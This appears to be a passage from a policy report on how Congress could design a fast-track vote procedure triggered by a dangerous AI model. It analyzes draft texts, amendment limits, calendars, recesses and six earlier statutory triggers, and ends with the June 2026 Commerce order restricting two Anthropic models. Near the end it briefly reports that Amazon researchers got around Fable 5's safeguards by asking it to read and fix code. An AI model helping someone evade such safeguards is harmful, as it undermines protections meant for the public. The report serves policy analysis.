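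The act also offers a precedent for letting GAO start the fast-track period. If an agency never submits an action as a rule, members can ask GAO whether it counts as one, and the Senate treats publication of GAO's opinion in the *Congressional Record* as the start of the 60 days. The Senate developed this practice without amending the act. The precedent supports using GAO as the certifier for a vote on AI, although the California episode shows that a Senate majority may accept GAO's finding only when it opens the fast track.

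### What text gets the vote

A Congressional Review Act resolution can cancel a rule in one sentence, but regulating a new kind of AI system could take hundreds of pages, which someone has to write before the vote. Congress could choose among four kinds of text.

Congress could draft the whole law years ahead and include it in the trigger. After certification, each chamber would vote yes or no on a text that companies, agencies and members had known for years. Nobody could add an unexpected provision, and both chambers would start with the same text. But the text would describe the technology as its drafters understood it, and any benchmark it named could go out of date as quickly as METR's did in 2026. Leaving blanks for a model's name or a date would not fix an outdated definition.

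The approach is also politically awkward. Opponents would fight the attached law as hard as if Congress were about to enact it, because a simple majority could do so later. Supporters with enough votes to overcome them might prefer to make the rules automatic, as Skladany proposes. The extra vote is useful because it lets Congress reject an outdated text, but Congress couldn't use it to fix the text.

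Executive branch officials could write a plan after the event, once they had seen the test results. Trade agreements work this way. The President submits a bill to carry out the agreement, House and Senate leaders introduce it, and Congress cannot amend it. Much of the bargaining happens beforehand, when committees hold informal "mock" markups of the draft.

An older law, under which the President could submit plans for reorganizing federal agencies until the end of 1984, shows how Congress can limit such a power. The President could revise a plan during the first 60 days, but only until a committee ordered a resolution on it reported. Members therefore had some influence over the plan's content, even though they could not amend it. A plan could not create a department, give an agency a function that existing law did not authorize, or cover more than one subject. It failed unless both chambers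 approved it within 90 days.

Congress gave itself a weaker check on military base closures. The 2005 list would take effect unless Congress rejected it as a whole, as Davis explains in *“Fast Track” Congressional Consideration of Recommendations of the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Commission*. Treating the list as a package stops members from trading exemptions for their own districts. The base closure recommendations came from a commission, but an AI plan from the White House would reflect the President's policy, and a President who disliked regulation could send an empty plan or none. The statute would need a default text for Congress to vote on if no plan arrived by a set day.

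Congress could instead order its own committees to write the bill by a deadline and give whatever they reported fast-track protection. This is roughly how budget reconciliation works, with committees instructed to produce legislation by a set date and Senate debate on the result limited to 20 hours. This route would involve the members who know most about AI and give both parties a role in the drafting. However, if a committee produced no bill, the chamber would have nothing to discharge from it. The overlapping jurisdictions that complicated the Obernolte-Trahan draft would also be a problem.

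Senators in the minority have a stronger reason to object, because they would be giving up the filibuster for a bill that nobody had written yet. Whoever wrote it would be tempted to add provisions that could not get 60 votes on their own, so the statute would need rules about what the bill could contain. Those rules would lead to disputes like the one over California's waivers.

The fourth choice is a single sentence that extends the interim authority. It might read: "That Congress extends for twelve months the interim authority that took effect on the certification of ______." The blank is for identifying the certification, and members would have nothing else to negotiate. They could debate the resolution within days, because they would already have agreed on the powers when they passed the trigger.

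The sentence can only continue what the statute already allows, so a member who wanted milder or stronger rules would have to accept the existing ones or reject them all. Congress could reduce this problem by dividing the powers into levels, each with its own resolution. The 2008 bank rescue released money in a similar way. According to a Congressional Research Service report (2008), the Treasury could hold up to $250 billion in troubled assets at any one time, then $350 billion after the President certified a need, and going higher required a further step by the President. For AI, one resolution could extend testing and reporting duties and another the power to delay a release. Each resolution would need its own debate time, so two or three levels are probably the practical limit.

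The one-sentence resolution looks like the best candidate for the guaranteed vote, because it is the only text that can be drafted without accurate prediction or a cooperative President. Its main drawback is that it postpones permanent legislation. Committees could use the twelve months to write that law, but they might instead wait until the powers are about to expire and extend them again. They would have a reason to start if they had to publish a draft before any second extension could use the fast track.

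### Why amendments are so hard to allow

Fast tracks usually bar amendments because if either chamber amends the bill, the two have to negotiate, and no procedure can force them to agree. The Congressional Research Service's *Expedited or “Fast-Track” Legislative Procedures* (2015) states that unless the rules bar every amendment, they cannot guarantee that a final text will reach the President.

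The War Powers Resolution requires the prompt appointment of a conference committee to negotiate differences between the House and Senate. The National Emergencies Act, a related 1970s statute, gives the negotiators 48 hours to agree before they must report that they have failed. Neither law forces an agreement or provides a next step if the House and Senate still disagree.

The ban on amendments gives whoever wrote the text almost complete control of the content. House members experienced this in late 2026 with a bill on federal permits. The Senate had negotiated it at length, and on November 30 the House Rules Committee sent it to the floor after voting down every proposed amendment. Representative Jim McGovern, the committee's top Democrat, objected to a "take it or leave it" vote on such a complex bill, as Neenan reported in *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* (2026).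 His complaint was fair, since the House had skipped its usual hearings and markups, but any House amendment would have sent the bill back to the Senate with about a month left in the Congress.

The same complaint would be strong against a 200-page AI law drafted in 2027 and voted on in 2030, but much weaker against one sentence.

Opponents can also use amendments to defeat a popular measure without voting against it. They can offer a change that most members of one chamber like but that the other chamber or the President will refuse. If the measure is a permanent AI law, a clause overriding state rules might work well.

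Some statutes allow small changes to a resolution's text. One part of the Trade Act lets members add or remove countries from a resolution. The Atomic Energy Act lets the majority leader change "does" to "does not", which turns an approval into a disapproval. An AI trigger could similarly let members change the length of an extension. But if the House chose six months and the Senate twelve, the two chambers would have different texts, and the delay of reconciling them would return.

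Congress could avoid that by writing two approved texts into the statute, one for six months and one for twelve. Each chamber would vote on the twelve-month text first and then on the six-month text as a fallback, and any text that passed both chambers would go to the President. Congress could also let only the first chamber amend and require the second to vote on what it receives, but the second chamber would have little reason to agree to that rule when voting on the trigger law. Two prewritten texts seem better because neither chamber would gain an advantage over the other.

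### A calendar for one design

The following illustrative calendar assumes that both chambers sit every weekday and that the Senate works eight hours a day. Its fast track uses the twelve-month resolution, gives committees 14 days, and limits debate to four hours in the House and ten in the Senate. The last column shows an ordinary bill under the best conditions, with willing leaders and 60 votes for cloture.

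| Day | Fast track | Ordinary bill, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The certifier publishes the finding | Same |
| 1 (Tuesday) | Leaders introduce the resolution in both chambers | A member introduces a bill; the House Rules Committee sets terms of debate |
| 2 (Wednesday) | Committees start hearings and classified briefings | The House passes the bill |
| 7 (Monday) | Hearings continue | The Senate leader moves to take up the bill |
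| 9 (Wednesday) | Hearings continue | The Senate holds its first cloture vote |
| 15 (Tuesday) | Automatic discharge from any committee that has not reported | Senate debate continues |
| 16 (Wednesday) | The House passes its resolution; the Senate starts debate | Senate debate continues |
| 17 (Thursday) | The Senate votes on the House resolution | Senate debate continues |
| 18 (Friday) | The President receives the resolution | Senate debate continues |
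| 21 (Monday) | The President considers it | The Senate passes the bill |
| 22 (Tuesday) | The President considers it | The President receives the bill |
| 30 (Wednesday) | Last day to sign or veto | The President considers it |
| 33 (Saturday) | | Last day to sign or veto |

Congress hardly needs a trigger when everyone cooperates. The fast track finishes only three days sooner than the ordinary bill, and it includes two weeks in committee, a stage the ordinary bill skips.

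The fast track differs most from ordinary procedure when opponents try to block a bill. If House leaders blocked an ordinary bill, supporters would need a discharge petition, and its required waiting periods alone would take more than nine weeks if the House sat four days a week. If 41 senators then refused cloture, the Senate would have no set date for a final vote. Under the fast track, the same opponents could make speeches, vote no and persuade others to do so, but the Senate would still vote on Day 17.

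A veto on Day 30 would send the resolution back to the House, where it began. With the ten-hour limit on Senate debate, both chambers could finish their override votes by Day 35.

Fourteen days in committee is a compromise. The disaster bill's two days may be enough for a single flood or fire, but members voting on an AI system would need to hear from the certifier, the developer and outside experts, and some of the evidence might be classified. Shortening the committee stage to a week would move the Senate vote to Day 10, which would still be too late for a fast release. With 14 days in committee, if the certifier took 21 days to make a finding and Congress took 17 more, the vote would come 38 days after the first warning, too late for a release as quick as GPT-6 Astra's. Interim authority would have to cover the weeks before the vote.

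### Recesses and the end of a Congress

Congress leaves Washington for most of August and for shorter breaks during the year, so the way a statute counts days can move the vote by more than a month. Calendar days are the simplest measure, but Day 17 might fall when Congress is away. Counting only days of session avoids this problem, but leaders can then delay the vote by meeting less often.

The Congressional Review Act's period for introducing a resolution counts every calendar day and stops only when a chamber leaves for more than three days under an adjournment resolution. The 1984 reorganization law counts in nearly the same way. This gives little protection against a recess, because Congress now spends most of its breaks holding pro forma sessions, meetings every few days that often last a few minutes and usually involve no votes. Neither chamber formally leaves for more than three days,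 so the clock keeps running while members are at home. A pro forma meeting can also count as a day of session. A short deadline for action could therefore expire in August, before members returned to vote.

A better rule for AI would treat committee work and voting separately. Committees can hold briefings and read evidence during a recess, so their 14-day limit could be counted in calendar days. The deadline for the final vote could move to the chamber's second day of recorded votes after the recess, with an outer limit of perhaps 30 days. Past that limit, the resolution would become the pending business at the chamber's next meeting, even a pro forma session, which would give leaders a reason to bring members back.

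Under the War Powers Resolution, if a report on the use of troops arrives while Congress is adjourned for more than three days, 30 percent of the members of each chamber can require their presiding officers to ask the President to convene Congress. This is a weak model for AI because pro forma sessions prevent such adjournments and the President can decline the request. Congressional leaders can call members back themselves, and a drafter could require them to do so when 30 percent of each chamber asks.

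The end of a Congress is harder to handle, because every pending resolution expires. The Congressional Review Act restarts its periods in the next session if a rule arrived too close to adjournment. The new periods begin on the fifteenth day of session in the Senate and the fifteenth legislative day in the House. When the presidency changes hands, the new Congress can therefore disapprove the old administration's last rules. For AI, waiting fifteen session days could delay action on a December certification until February. The AI statute could instead require the leaders to reintroduce the resolution on the day after the new House adopts its rules, and could count committee days already used toward the committee's deadline.

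### The House rules of January 2027

A fast-track clock that runs into a new Congress also depends on the rules the House adopts on the first day. Fast-track clauses have the force of House rules, which the House adopts anew every two years. By custom, the resolution adopting those rules also renews the procedures in existing statutes, as the U.S. Government Publishing Office notes. A new majority that disliked an AI trigger could leave the trigger's House clauses out of that resolution. It could also stop the clock later with a special rule, as House Republicans did in 2025 for votes on the emergencies behind some of Trump's tariffs.

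Democrats will write the next package, due in January 2027, because they won both chambers in November, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which used Associated Press race calls. By early December they had 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three races undecided, and would hold 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *Hakeem Jeffries anunță primele măsuri ale democraților în Congresul SUA*, from the Romanian agency Mediafax, citing Reuters. The new Congress convenes on January 3, according to IBTimes UK's *Jeffries Sets Out Democrats' First Priorities* (2026).

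A fast track that limits debate would let the new Democratic majority in the Senate pass an AI resolution without Republican votes, whereas an ordinary bill would need four Republicans for cloture. Overriding a veto would still take 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans if everyone voted. Trump said before the election that he would "become Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but also that the two sides would "probably make deals". He could also veto the bill that creates the trigger.

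The House can adopt its rules package for the 120th Congress by simple majority, without the Senate or the President. The package could include a standing rule that sends a one-sentence AI resolution to the House floor within 17 days of a defined finding, such as a GAO report or a developer's Critical rating. The House Rules Committee heard members' proposals for the new rules on September 2, as it had announced in *Member Day Hearing on Proposed Rules Changes for the 120th Congress* (2026). In the weeks after the election, the incoming majority was still settling committee leadership and possible select committees, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

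The rule would last two years and bind only the House. It could not give any agency interim authority, so the measure that reached the floor would have to do something else, perhaps direct the Commerce Department to test the named model before wider release. The Senate could still filibuster that measure. The House would learn whether its committees could prepare in two weeks for a vote on a frontier model, and it could correct the rule's clauses before anyone tried to put them into a statute.

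## What happened to earlier statutory triggers

Three earlier laws started a fast-track procedure in Congress when a figure crossed a set threshold, which makes them the closest precedents for an AI trigger. Two concerned Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, and the third concerned economic growth. By 2021, figures had crossed the thresholds in two of these laws a total of 16 times and had never crossed the threshold in the other. Those 16 cases led to five floor votes, all in the Senate, and no new law.

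### The Medicare funding warning

When Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare in 2003, it also set a threshold for the share of the program's costs paid from general tax revenue. Payroll taxes and premiums cover part of the costs, and general revenue covers most of the rest. If Medicare's trustees project in two consecutive annual reports that the general revenue share will exceed 45% in the current fiscal year or any of the next six, they issue a funding warning.

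According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022), the President must send Congress a bill that responds to the warning within 15 days of submitting the next budget, and the party leaders in each chamber must introduce it within three days of session. House committees then have until June 30 to report that bill or another one. If the House has not voted by July 30 on a bill that would bring the share back under 45%, members must wait at least another 30 days before moving to discharge such a bill from committee. The member who makes the motion must support the bill, and a fifth of the House must second the motion.

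Senators can vote to discharge the Finance Committee after two hours of debate, but the law does not limit debate on the bill itself, so 41 senators could still block it.

The trustees issued eleven warnings, one each year from 2007 to 2013 and from 2018 to 2021. Presidents answered only one of them, when George W. Bush sent Congress a bill in February 2008. Leaders introduced it in both chambers. On July 24, six days before the House's July 30 date, the Democratic majority voted to switch off the House procedure for the rest of that Congress. In January 2009, the House switched it off for two more years in the resolution that adopted its rules.

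As of 2022 the House had not switched the procedure off again, and the warnings continued, so those two votes do not explain what happened in later years. In March 2012 Representative Paul Ryan and Senator Jeff Sessions, both Republicans, wrote to President Obama that the law required him to submit a proposal. Republicans controlled the House, and the law also required House committees to report a bill whether or not the President sent one, but the Congressional Research Service lists no such bill.

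The law did not cut spending if Congress failed to act, and it did not penalize a President who sent no bill. Presidents Bush and Obama both treated the duty to send one as advisory, because the Constitution lets the President recommend measures "as he shall judge necessary and expedient". The Congressional Research Service doubts that this objection holds when the President is free to choose the bill's contents. No court has accepted the broad version of the objection or ordered a President to send a bill. An AI trigger that depended on a White House plan could stall in the same way.

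Members who disliked the 45% line could also reasonably argue that it rewarded the wrong remedy. On 2012 estimates, general revenue paid for 50.5% of Medicare's $585 billion cost. To reach 45%, Congress could have raised payroll taxes or premiums by $32.5 billion, cut hospital spending by $59 billion, or cut spending on doctors and outpatient care by about $108 billion. The hospital cuts would have improved the ratio while saving almost no general revenue, since payroll taxes pay for most hospital coverage. This flaw made the measure easy to dismiss, as an AI benchmark with little connection to danger would be.

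It is also unclear how many members wanted the trigger to work. One House critic said in a *Congressional Record* speech, available on GovInfo, that Republicans had added it late in 2003 to win over conservatives who disliked the drug bill. If that is right, the trigger had served its purpose for many of its supporters once the bill passed.

### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required a savings proposal when its own Medicare trigger was met. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017), the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare compared the projected growth in spending per person, averaged over five years, with a target based on inflation each year. If projected growth exceeded the target, a new board of 15 members had to write the proposal. If the board failed to, the Secretary of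 Health and Human Services had to write it.

The proposal then went to Congress under fast-track procedures. Members could amend it, but only if their version saved at least as much. If Congress enacted nothing, the Secretary had to carry out the original proposal on August 15. The designers wanted appointed experts to make unpopular decisions that elected members kept avoiding. Because the cuts were automatic, a committee could not block them by failing to act.

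The trigger was never met. The actuary found each year from 2013 that growth would stay below the target, according to KFF, a health policy organization. No President nominated anyone to the board, which had nothing to do until the actuary found otherwise. In 2016 the actuary projected that the first breach would come in 2017, but a year later the projected date was 2021. This was partly because Medicare spending per person had grown by 1.11% in 2016 rather than the expected 1.79%, but mainly because the law switched to a looser target from 2018.

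House Republicans opposed the board from the start. In January 2013, 2015 and 2017, the resolutions adopting the House rules turned off the board's fast-track procedure in that chamber. The Secretary would still have had to make the cuts unless a new law prevented them. The 2010 act had given opponents one chance to pass such a law, through a joint resolution with fixed wording that members could introduce in January 2017 and that the Senate would debate for at most ten hours. Congress did not enact it. In November 2017 the House passed a separate repeal bill, H.R. 849, by 307 to 111, and in February 2018 Congress abolished the board as part of a large budget law.

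The repeal came three years before the first breach that the actuary expected. The board's powers gave hospitals, drug companies and members of both parties a reason to remove it, and they had eight years without a breach in which to try. By contrast, the Medicare funding warning, which threatened nobody, was still among the procedures in the House manual for the Congress that began in 2025. An AI trigger with strong interim powers would likely face similar opposition, especially if several years pass without a certification and the law comes to look unnecessary.

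### The low-growth procedure

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, whose deficit cuts led to *Bowsher v. Synar*, also let Congress suspend limits on spending and deficits when economic growth was low, because those limits make it harder to stimulate a weak economy. *Suspension of Budget Enforcement Procedures During Low Economic Growth* (Keith 2008) describes how the suspension procedure worked in its final form.

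The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's forecasting agency, had to send a report if it or the White House budget office expected the economy to shrink for two quarters in a row, or if the Commerce Department reported growth below 1% for the two latest quarters. The Senate majority leader then had to introduce a joint resolution, with fixed wording, that suspended five budget controls. The Budget Committee had to report the resolution without changes within five days or be automatically discharged from considering it. The Senate then had to vote within five session days, with no amendments and at most five hours of debate.

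This fast-track procedure worked as intended. CBO sent five reports, and the Senate voted on a resolution after each one.

| CBO report | Senate vote | Days between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 23, 1991 | January 31, 1991 | 8 | Rejected, 2–97 |
| April 30, 1991 | May 9, 1991 | 9 | Rejected, 5–92 |
| July 29, 1991 | September 19, 1991 | 52 | Rejected, 8–88 |
| October 31, 2001 | November 13, 2001 | 13 | Rejected, 1–99 |
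| January 30, 2002 | February 14, 2002 | 15 | Rejected by voice vote |

Senator Jim Sasser, the Democrat who chaired the Budget Committee in 1991, compared the procedure to a circuit breaker. In a speech that Budget Counsel (2017) reproduces, he called it "a device that operates automatically to force us, then, to exercise judgement" and then urged the Senate to vote no.

Senators had several reasons for rejecting the resolutions. In January 1991 the bipartisan budget deal between Congress and the President was only three months old, and many economists expected a short recession. Members could also take the milder step of labeling particular spending as an emergency to exempt it from the limits, whereas the resolution would have removed all five controls at once. In November 2001 Senator Kent Conrad, the committee's chairman, objected that that year's resolution would remove all five for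 two years. The one-sentence AI resolution described in the previous section could fail for a similar reason, since members may reject an all-or-nothing text if they can get most of what they want from something narrower.

Another argument in the 1991 debate was that if the recession lasted, CBO would have to report again the next quarter and the Senate could reconsider. A trigger that recurs makes it easier to vote no each time. In February 2002, senators gave up the 30 minutes of debate they had agreed to and rejected the resolution without a speech on its merits.

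CBO's part went smoothly because the statute specified the statistic, the agency that produced it and the threshold, which left CBO almost nothing to judge. In April 1991 it reported four days after the Commerce Department published the growth figures, and in July it took three days. No AI measure is as settled as those growth figures. The five reports still offer some support for using a certifier that answers to Congress, as long as its finding only starts a vote.

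The House never voted, perhaps partly because of one word in the statute. Under the US Code's *Suspension in event of war or low growth* (2021), the House majority leader "may" introduce the resolution, while the Senate majority leader "shall". Both chambers faced the same five reports under the same law, which makes this the closest thing to a controlled comparison on this subject, though an imperfect one. The law set no deadline for a House floor vote, and once the Senate had rejected a resolution by 97 to 2, the House had little reason to take it up. In 2001 the chairman of the House Budget Committee, Jim Nussle, advised against a vote because Congress had more selective tools, which was also the reason senators gave.

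In 1997 Congress also introduced an error into the law by renumbering the paragraph on CBO's low-growth reports without correcting the clause that referred to it. The trigger therefore pointed to the wrong paragraph in 2001, but the Senate voted anyway. If an AI law contained a similar error, a developer facing restrictions under it would probably use the error to challenge them in court.

The procedure expired in September 2006. In April 2008 the Commerce Department reported growth of 0.6% for each of the two latest quarters, which would have met the test. Eleven weeks earlier, Bush had signed a stimulus law that added $168 billion to deficits over two years. A forecast might have set off the old procedure sooner. Still, when both parties and the President agreed that the economy needed help, Congress passed a law through the ordinary process before the official statistics would have triggered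 the old one.

### Base closures and the bank rescue

Two other laws used a disapproval rule, under which an executive action goes ahead unless Congress enacts a measure to stop it. Neither had a numerical trigger, but both guaranteed members a chance to vote, and both achieved what their sponsors intended.

Congress found it almost impossible to close military bases one at a time because local members defended each one. From 1988, it handed the choice to commissions, which produced a single list in each round. In the later rounds, the President had to accept or reject the whole list. If the President accepted it, Congress had 45 days to enact a joint resolution of disapproval.

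Opponents got a floor vote in all five base-closure rounds and lost each one heavily. The House rejected disapproval by 381 to 43 in 1989, 364 to 60 in 1991, 343 to 75 in 1995 and 324 to 85 in 2005. The Senate held the 1993 vote and rejected disapproval by 83 to 12. Most members had no base on the list and some reason to want the savings. Members who did have a base on the list could vote against the closures on the record without preventing them.

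The Pentagon asked for another round of base closures several times in the 2010s, and Congress refused to authorize one. Members had accepted the results of a process they had already started, but they were unwilling to start it again once they knew what it would do.

The bank rescue law of October 2008 applied the same kind of rule to funding. To release the last $350 billion of the law's $700 billion, the President had to send Congress a written plan. The Treasury would get the money after 15 days unless Congress enacted a resolution of disapproval, which had fast-track protection in both chambers. On January 12, 2009, President Bush made the request on behalf of President-elect Obama.

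The Senate rejected disapproval by 52 to 42 three days later, which ensured that the Treasury would get the money. The House still voted for disapproval on January 22, by 270 to 155. If the law had required both chambers to approve the release, the House could have blocked it. But it might not have, because members voted knowing that they couldn't change the outcome. Some who voted against the unpopular rescue might have supported it if the banks had depended on their votes.

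In one respect, the bank case is the closest of the six to an AI emergency, because Congress had given the executive branch large, temporary powers over an industry and had to decide within days whether to let them grow. Congress voted on time, even though the request arrived eight days before a change of President. However, the outgoing and incoming Presidents both wanted the money, and Congress could not count on such agreement in an AI emergency.

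### National emergencies and the stopped clock

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 has the longest record. When a President declares a national emergency, powers in many other statutes become available. The act lets Congress end the emergency by joint resolution, which the President can veto. (In the original version both chambers could end it without the President, until *INS v. Chadha* ruled out such arrangements.)

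The deadlines are strict on paper. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a committee has 15 calendar days to report the resolution, and the full chamber then has three days to vote. The second chamber gets the same 18 days. A Senate committee that misses its deadline is discharged automatically, while in the House a member has to move to discharge the committee. The act also provides that every six months during an emergency, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were "forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies.

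Congress has done very little under the six-month review clause. The Congressional Research Service found two reviews, both by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1980 and both about Iran, and then no public record of another discussion for 25 years. Congress has treated the clause as permission to vote rather than a requirement, since there is no penalty for missing a review and the emergency continues without one.

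The first resolution to end an emergency came in 2005, and it may have been one of the most effective. After Hurricane Katrina, Bush declared an emergency to suspend wage rules on rebuilding contracts. Representative George Miller introduced a resolution to end it on October 20. Bush revoked the declaration on November 3, the fourteenth day, just before Miller could have moved to discharge the committee. Members of Bush's own party were also pressuring him, so the deadline was probably not the only cause. Congress never voted on the resolution, so a count of votes would leave this case out.

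By early 2025 members had introduced 16 such resolutions. The table shows the ones that reached a vote on passage.

| Emergency | House | Senate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border, early 2019 | Passed, 245–182 | Passed, 59–41 | Trump vetoed it; the House failed to override, 248–181 |
| Southern border, fall 2019 | Passed, 236–174 | Passed, 54–41 | Trump vetoed it; the Senate failed to override, 53–36 |
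| COVID-19, March 2022 | No vote | Passed, 48–47 | Expired |
| COVID-19, November 2022 | No vote | Passed, 62–36 | Expired |
| COVID-19, 2023 | Passed, 229–197 | Passed, 68–23 | President Biden signed it |
| Five sanctions emergencies, 2023 | All rejected, none with more than 30 votes in favor | No vote | Rejected |

The only resolution that became law ended an emergency that Biden had already said he would end the following month. In 2019, majorities in both chambers voted twice to end an emergency that President Trump wanted to keep, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him. The first override attempt fell 38 votes short in the House, and the second fell seven votes short in the Senate.

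Leaders in both chambers usually set the terms for these votes themselves, through a special rule in the House or unanimous consent in the Senate. The statutory deadlines still had some influence. In both 2019 cases the Senate took the resolution from its committee on the fifteenth day after referral, and any senator who disliked the agreed terms could have insisted on the statutory ones.

House leaders have also prevented votes by changing the procedure. In 2021, Representative Paul Gosar, a Republican, introduced a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency. The Democratic-led House passed a rule suspending the act's procedures for that resolution. Gosar introduced an identical one two days later, so the House passed a second rule covering every resolution on the same emergency. When the Senate voted in 2022 to end the emergency, the House did not have to act.

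In 2025 House Republicans found a neater method, which was to stop counting days. On February 1 President Trump had declared an emergency over fentanyl smuggling, which he used to put tariffs on Canadian goods. Under the National Emergencies Act, a member must wait 15 calendar days before moving to discharge the committee from a resolution ending an emergency. In March the House adopted H.Res. 211, a rule for debating a spending bill. Its fourth section provided that, for a resolution ending the fentanyl emergency, no day for the rest of that year's session would "constitute a calendar day" under the Act. Members therefore could not move to discharge such a resolution during that time.

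The House stopped the clock without repealing the act, voting on the tariffs or getting the Senate's agreement. Because the clause was part of a rule for a spending bill, Republicans who opposed the tariffs would have had to hold up government funding to defeat it. In April, Timothy Kennedy, a New York Democrat, offered a resolution to make the days count again (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amending House Resolution 211*, 2025). It went to the Rules Committee, which was controlled by the same majority that had stopped the clock.

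The block needed renewing in 2026. Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the House should wait for a pending Supreme Court decision on the tariffs, but on February 10 three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat his rule to renew the block, according to The Straits Times' *US House votes against Canada tariffs in rare rebuke to Trump*. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency, with six Republicans in favor and one Democrat against. The Los Angeles Times' *House votes to slap back Trump's tariffs on Canada* (2026) reported that Trump warned within minutes that any Republican who voted against tariffs would "seriously suffer the consequences" at the next election.

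The act gives the House 18 days to vote after a committee receives a resolution. This vote came more than a year after the emergency began. The Senate had already voted twice against the Canadian tariffs, but the House vote fell 68 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The votes in both chambers had not ended the tariffs when, later that month, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorize them.

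### What separated the cases

| Law | What started the process | If Congress did nothing | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare funding warning | General revenue projected above 45% of costs | Nothing changed | 11 warnings by 2021, one presidential bill, no new law |
| Independent Payment Advisory Board | Spending growth projected above a target | Cuts took effect | Never started; Congress repealed it |
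| Low-growth procedure | Two quarters of low growth | Budget limits stayed | Five Senate votes, all against suspension |
| Base closures | A commission's list, accepted by the executive branch | Bases closed | Five votes, and all five lists stood |
| Bank rescue fund | The President's request | The Treasury got the money | The chambers disagreed, and the money went out |
| National Emergencies Act | The President's declaration | The emergency continued | One resolution signed and two vetoed by early 2025 |

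In almost every case, the outcome was whatever the law provided for if Congress did nothing. Bases closed, the Treasury got its money, emergencies continued and the budget limits stayed. The exception is the signed COVID-19 resolution, whose result the President had already accepted. The Congressional Review Act's 43 repeals also each needed a President willing to sign. So in an AI trigger, the rule for what happens without a vote may matter more than the vote itself. On this record, interim authority would probably expire if the law required Congress to extend it, and probably continue if the law required Congress to stop it.

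Under all six laws, a simple majority in either chamber could switch off that chamber's part of the procedure, but the effects differed. When the House switched off its Medicare procedure in 2008, the trustees' warnings and the Senate procedure remained, but neither could cut spending or guarantee a final vote on a bill. When the House switched off the board's fast track, the automatic cuts remained. Leaders have the most to gain from disabling a vote when they prefer what happens without one. Under the National Emergencies Act, for example, stopping the clock kept the tariffs in place without a vote, as Trump's supporters wanted.

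A default that neither party liked would give both a reason to protect the vote, but Congress repealed the Medicare board, which had roughly that kind of default. The base-closure lists lasted better because they hurt only a few districts and each round ended quickly. An AI trigger could also be brief if it gave interim authority a short fixed term, but the companies affected would be few, rich and well organized, more like the hospitals than the base towns.

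All the switch-offs described here took place in the House, under both parties. In the Senate, Democratic leaders introduced every resolution the low-growth law required in 1991, 2001 and 2002, though most Democratic senators opposed them. One reason for the difference is that the House can use a special rule to change its procedure for a particular measure in an afternoon, and the Senate has nothing as convenient. Another is that little was at stake in the low-growth votes, since everyone knew the outcome in advance. The 2019 votes on the border emergency were harder for the Senate's Republican majority, but it let both go ahead. Both resolutions passed, and Trump vetoed them.

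A larger majority also makes it easier for House leaders to block a vote. In February 2026 the Republicans held 218 House seats to the Democrats' 214, so three defections were enough to defeat Johnson's rule. With at least 259 seats in January 2027, Democratic leaders could lose 41 of their own members and still pass a similar rule without Republican votes. They might not want to block a vote on AI, but a trigger also has to survive later majorities.

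Six laws are too few to show which features cause success. The five low-growth votes involved many of the same senators and the same arguments, so they provide less evidence than five separate tests would. The same is true of the eleven Medicare warnings. The features also overlap. Both disapproval rules that worked had the President's support, so the effect of the rule is hard to separate from the effect of that support. Congress may also write weak triggers for subjects on which it does not want to act, in which case its reluctance, and not only the weak design, would explain the failure.

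There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a law can produce a vote within about two weeks when Congress is in session if it orders a named leader to introduce a fixed text, discharges the committee automatically and limits debate. The Senate voted that quickly four times, and its fifth vote took 52 days because of the August recess. There is much less evidence that such a law can get members to vote yes, and none from these cases that it can overcome a President's veto.

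Some of the hardest parts of an AI trigger have no precedent among the six earlier triggers. The Medicare and growth laws used figures from government forecasters and statisticians, which no private company could change by withholding a product from testing. A false alarm in 1991 took up a few hours of Senate debate, but a false certification of an AI model could keep a company's main product off the market.

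## Setting the government's powers while Congress decides

Interim authority would last only weeks, but in that time it could deprive a developer of its main product or, if too weak, leave a dangerous model in public use. The executive branch has already restricted AI models once without a law written for the purpose, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two new Anthropic models in June 2026. Its actions are the best available evidence of what officials do when Congress hasn't given them a more suitable power.

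### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12 it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

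The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

Both uses were new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters in Congress thought the department lacked that power. The order also applied to all foreign nationals, while the regulation concerns users from specified countries, including China and Russia, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's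 blog. Letters of this kind are common but usually deal with sales to particular customers, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown still accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's concern some basis in fact.

The concern came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process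 that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

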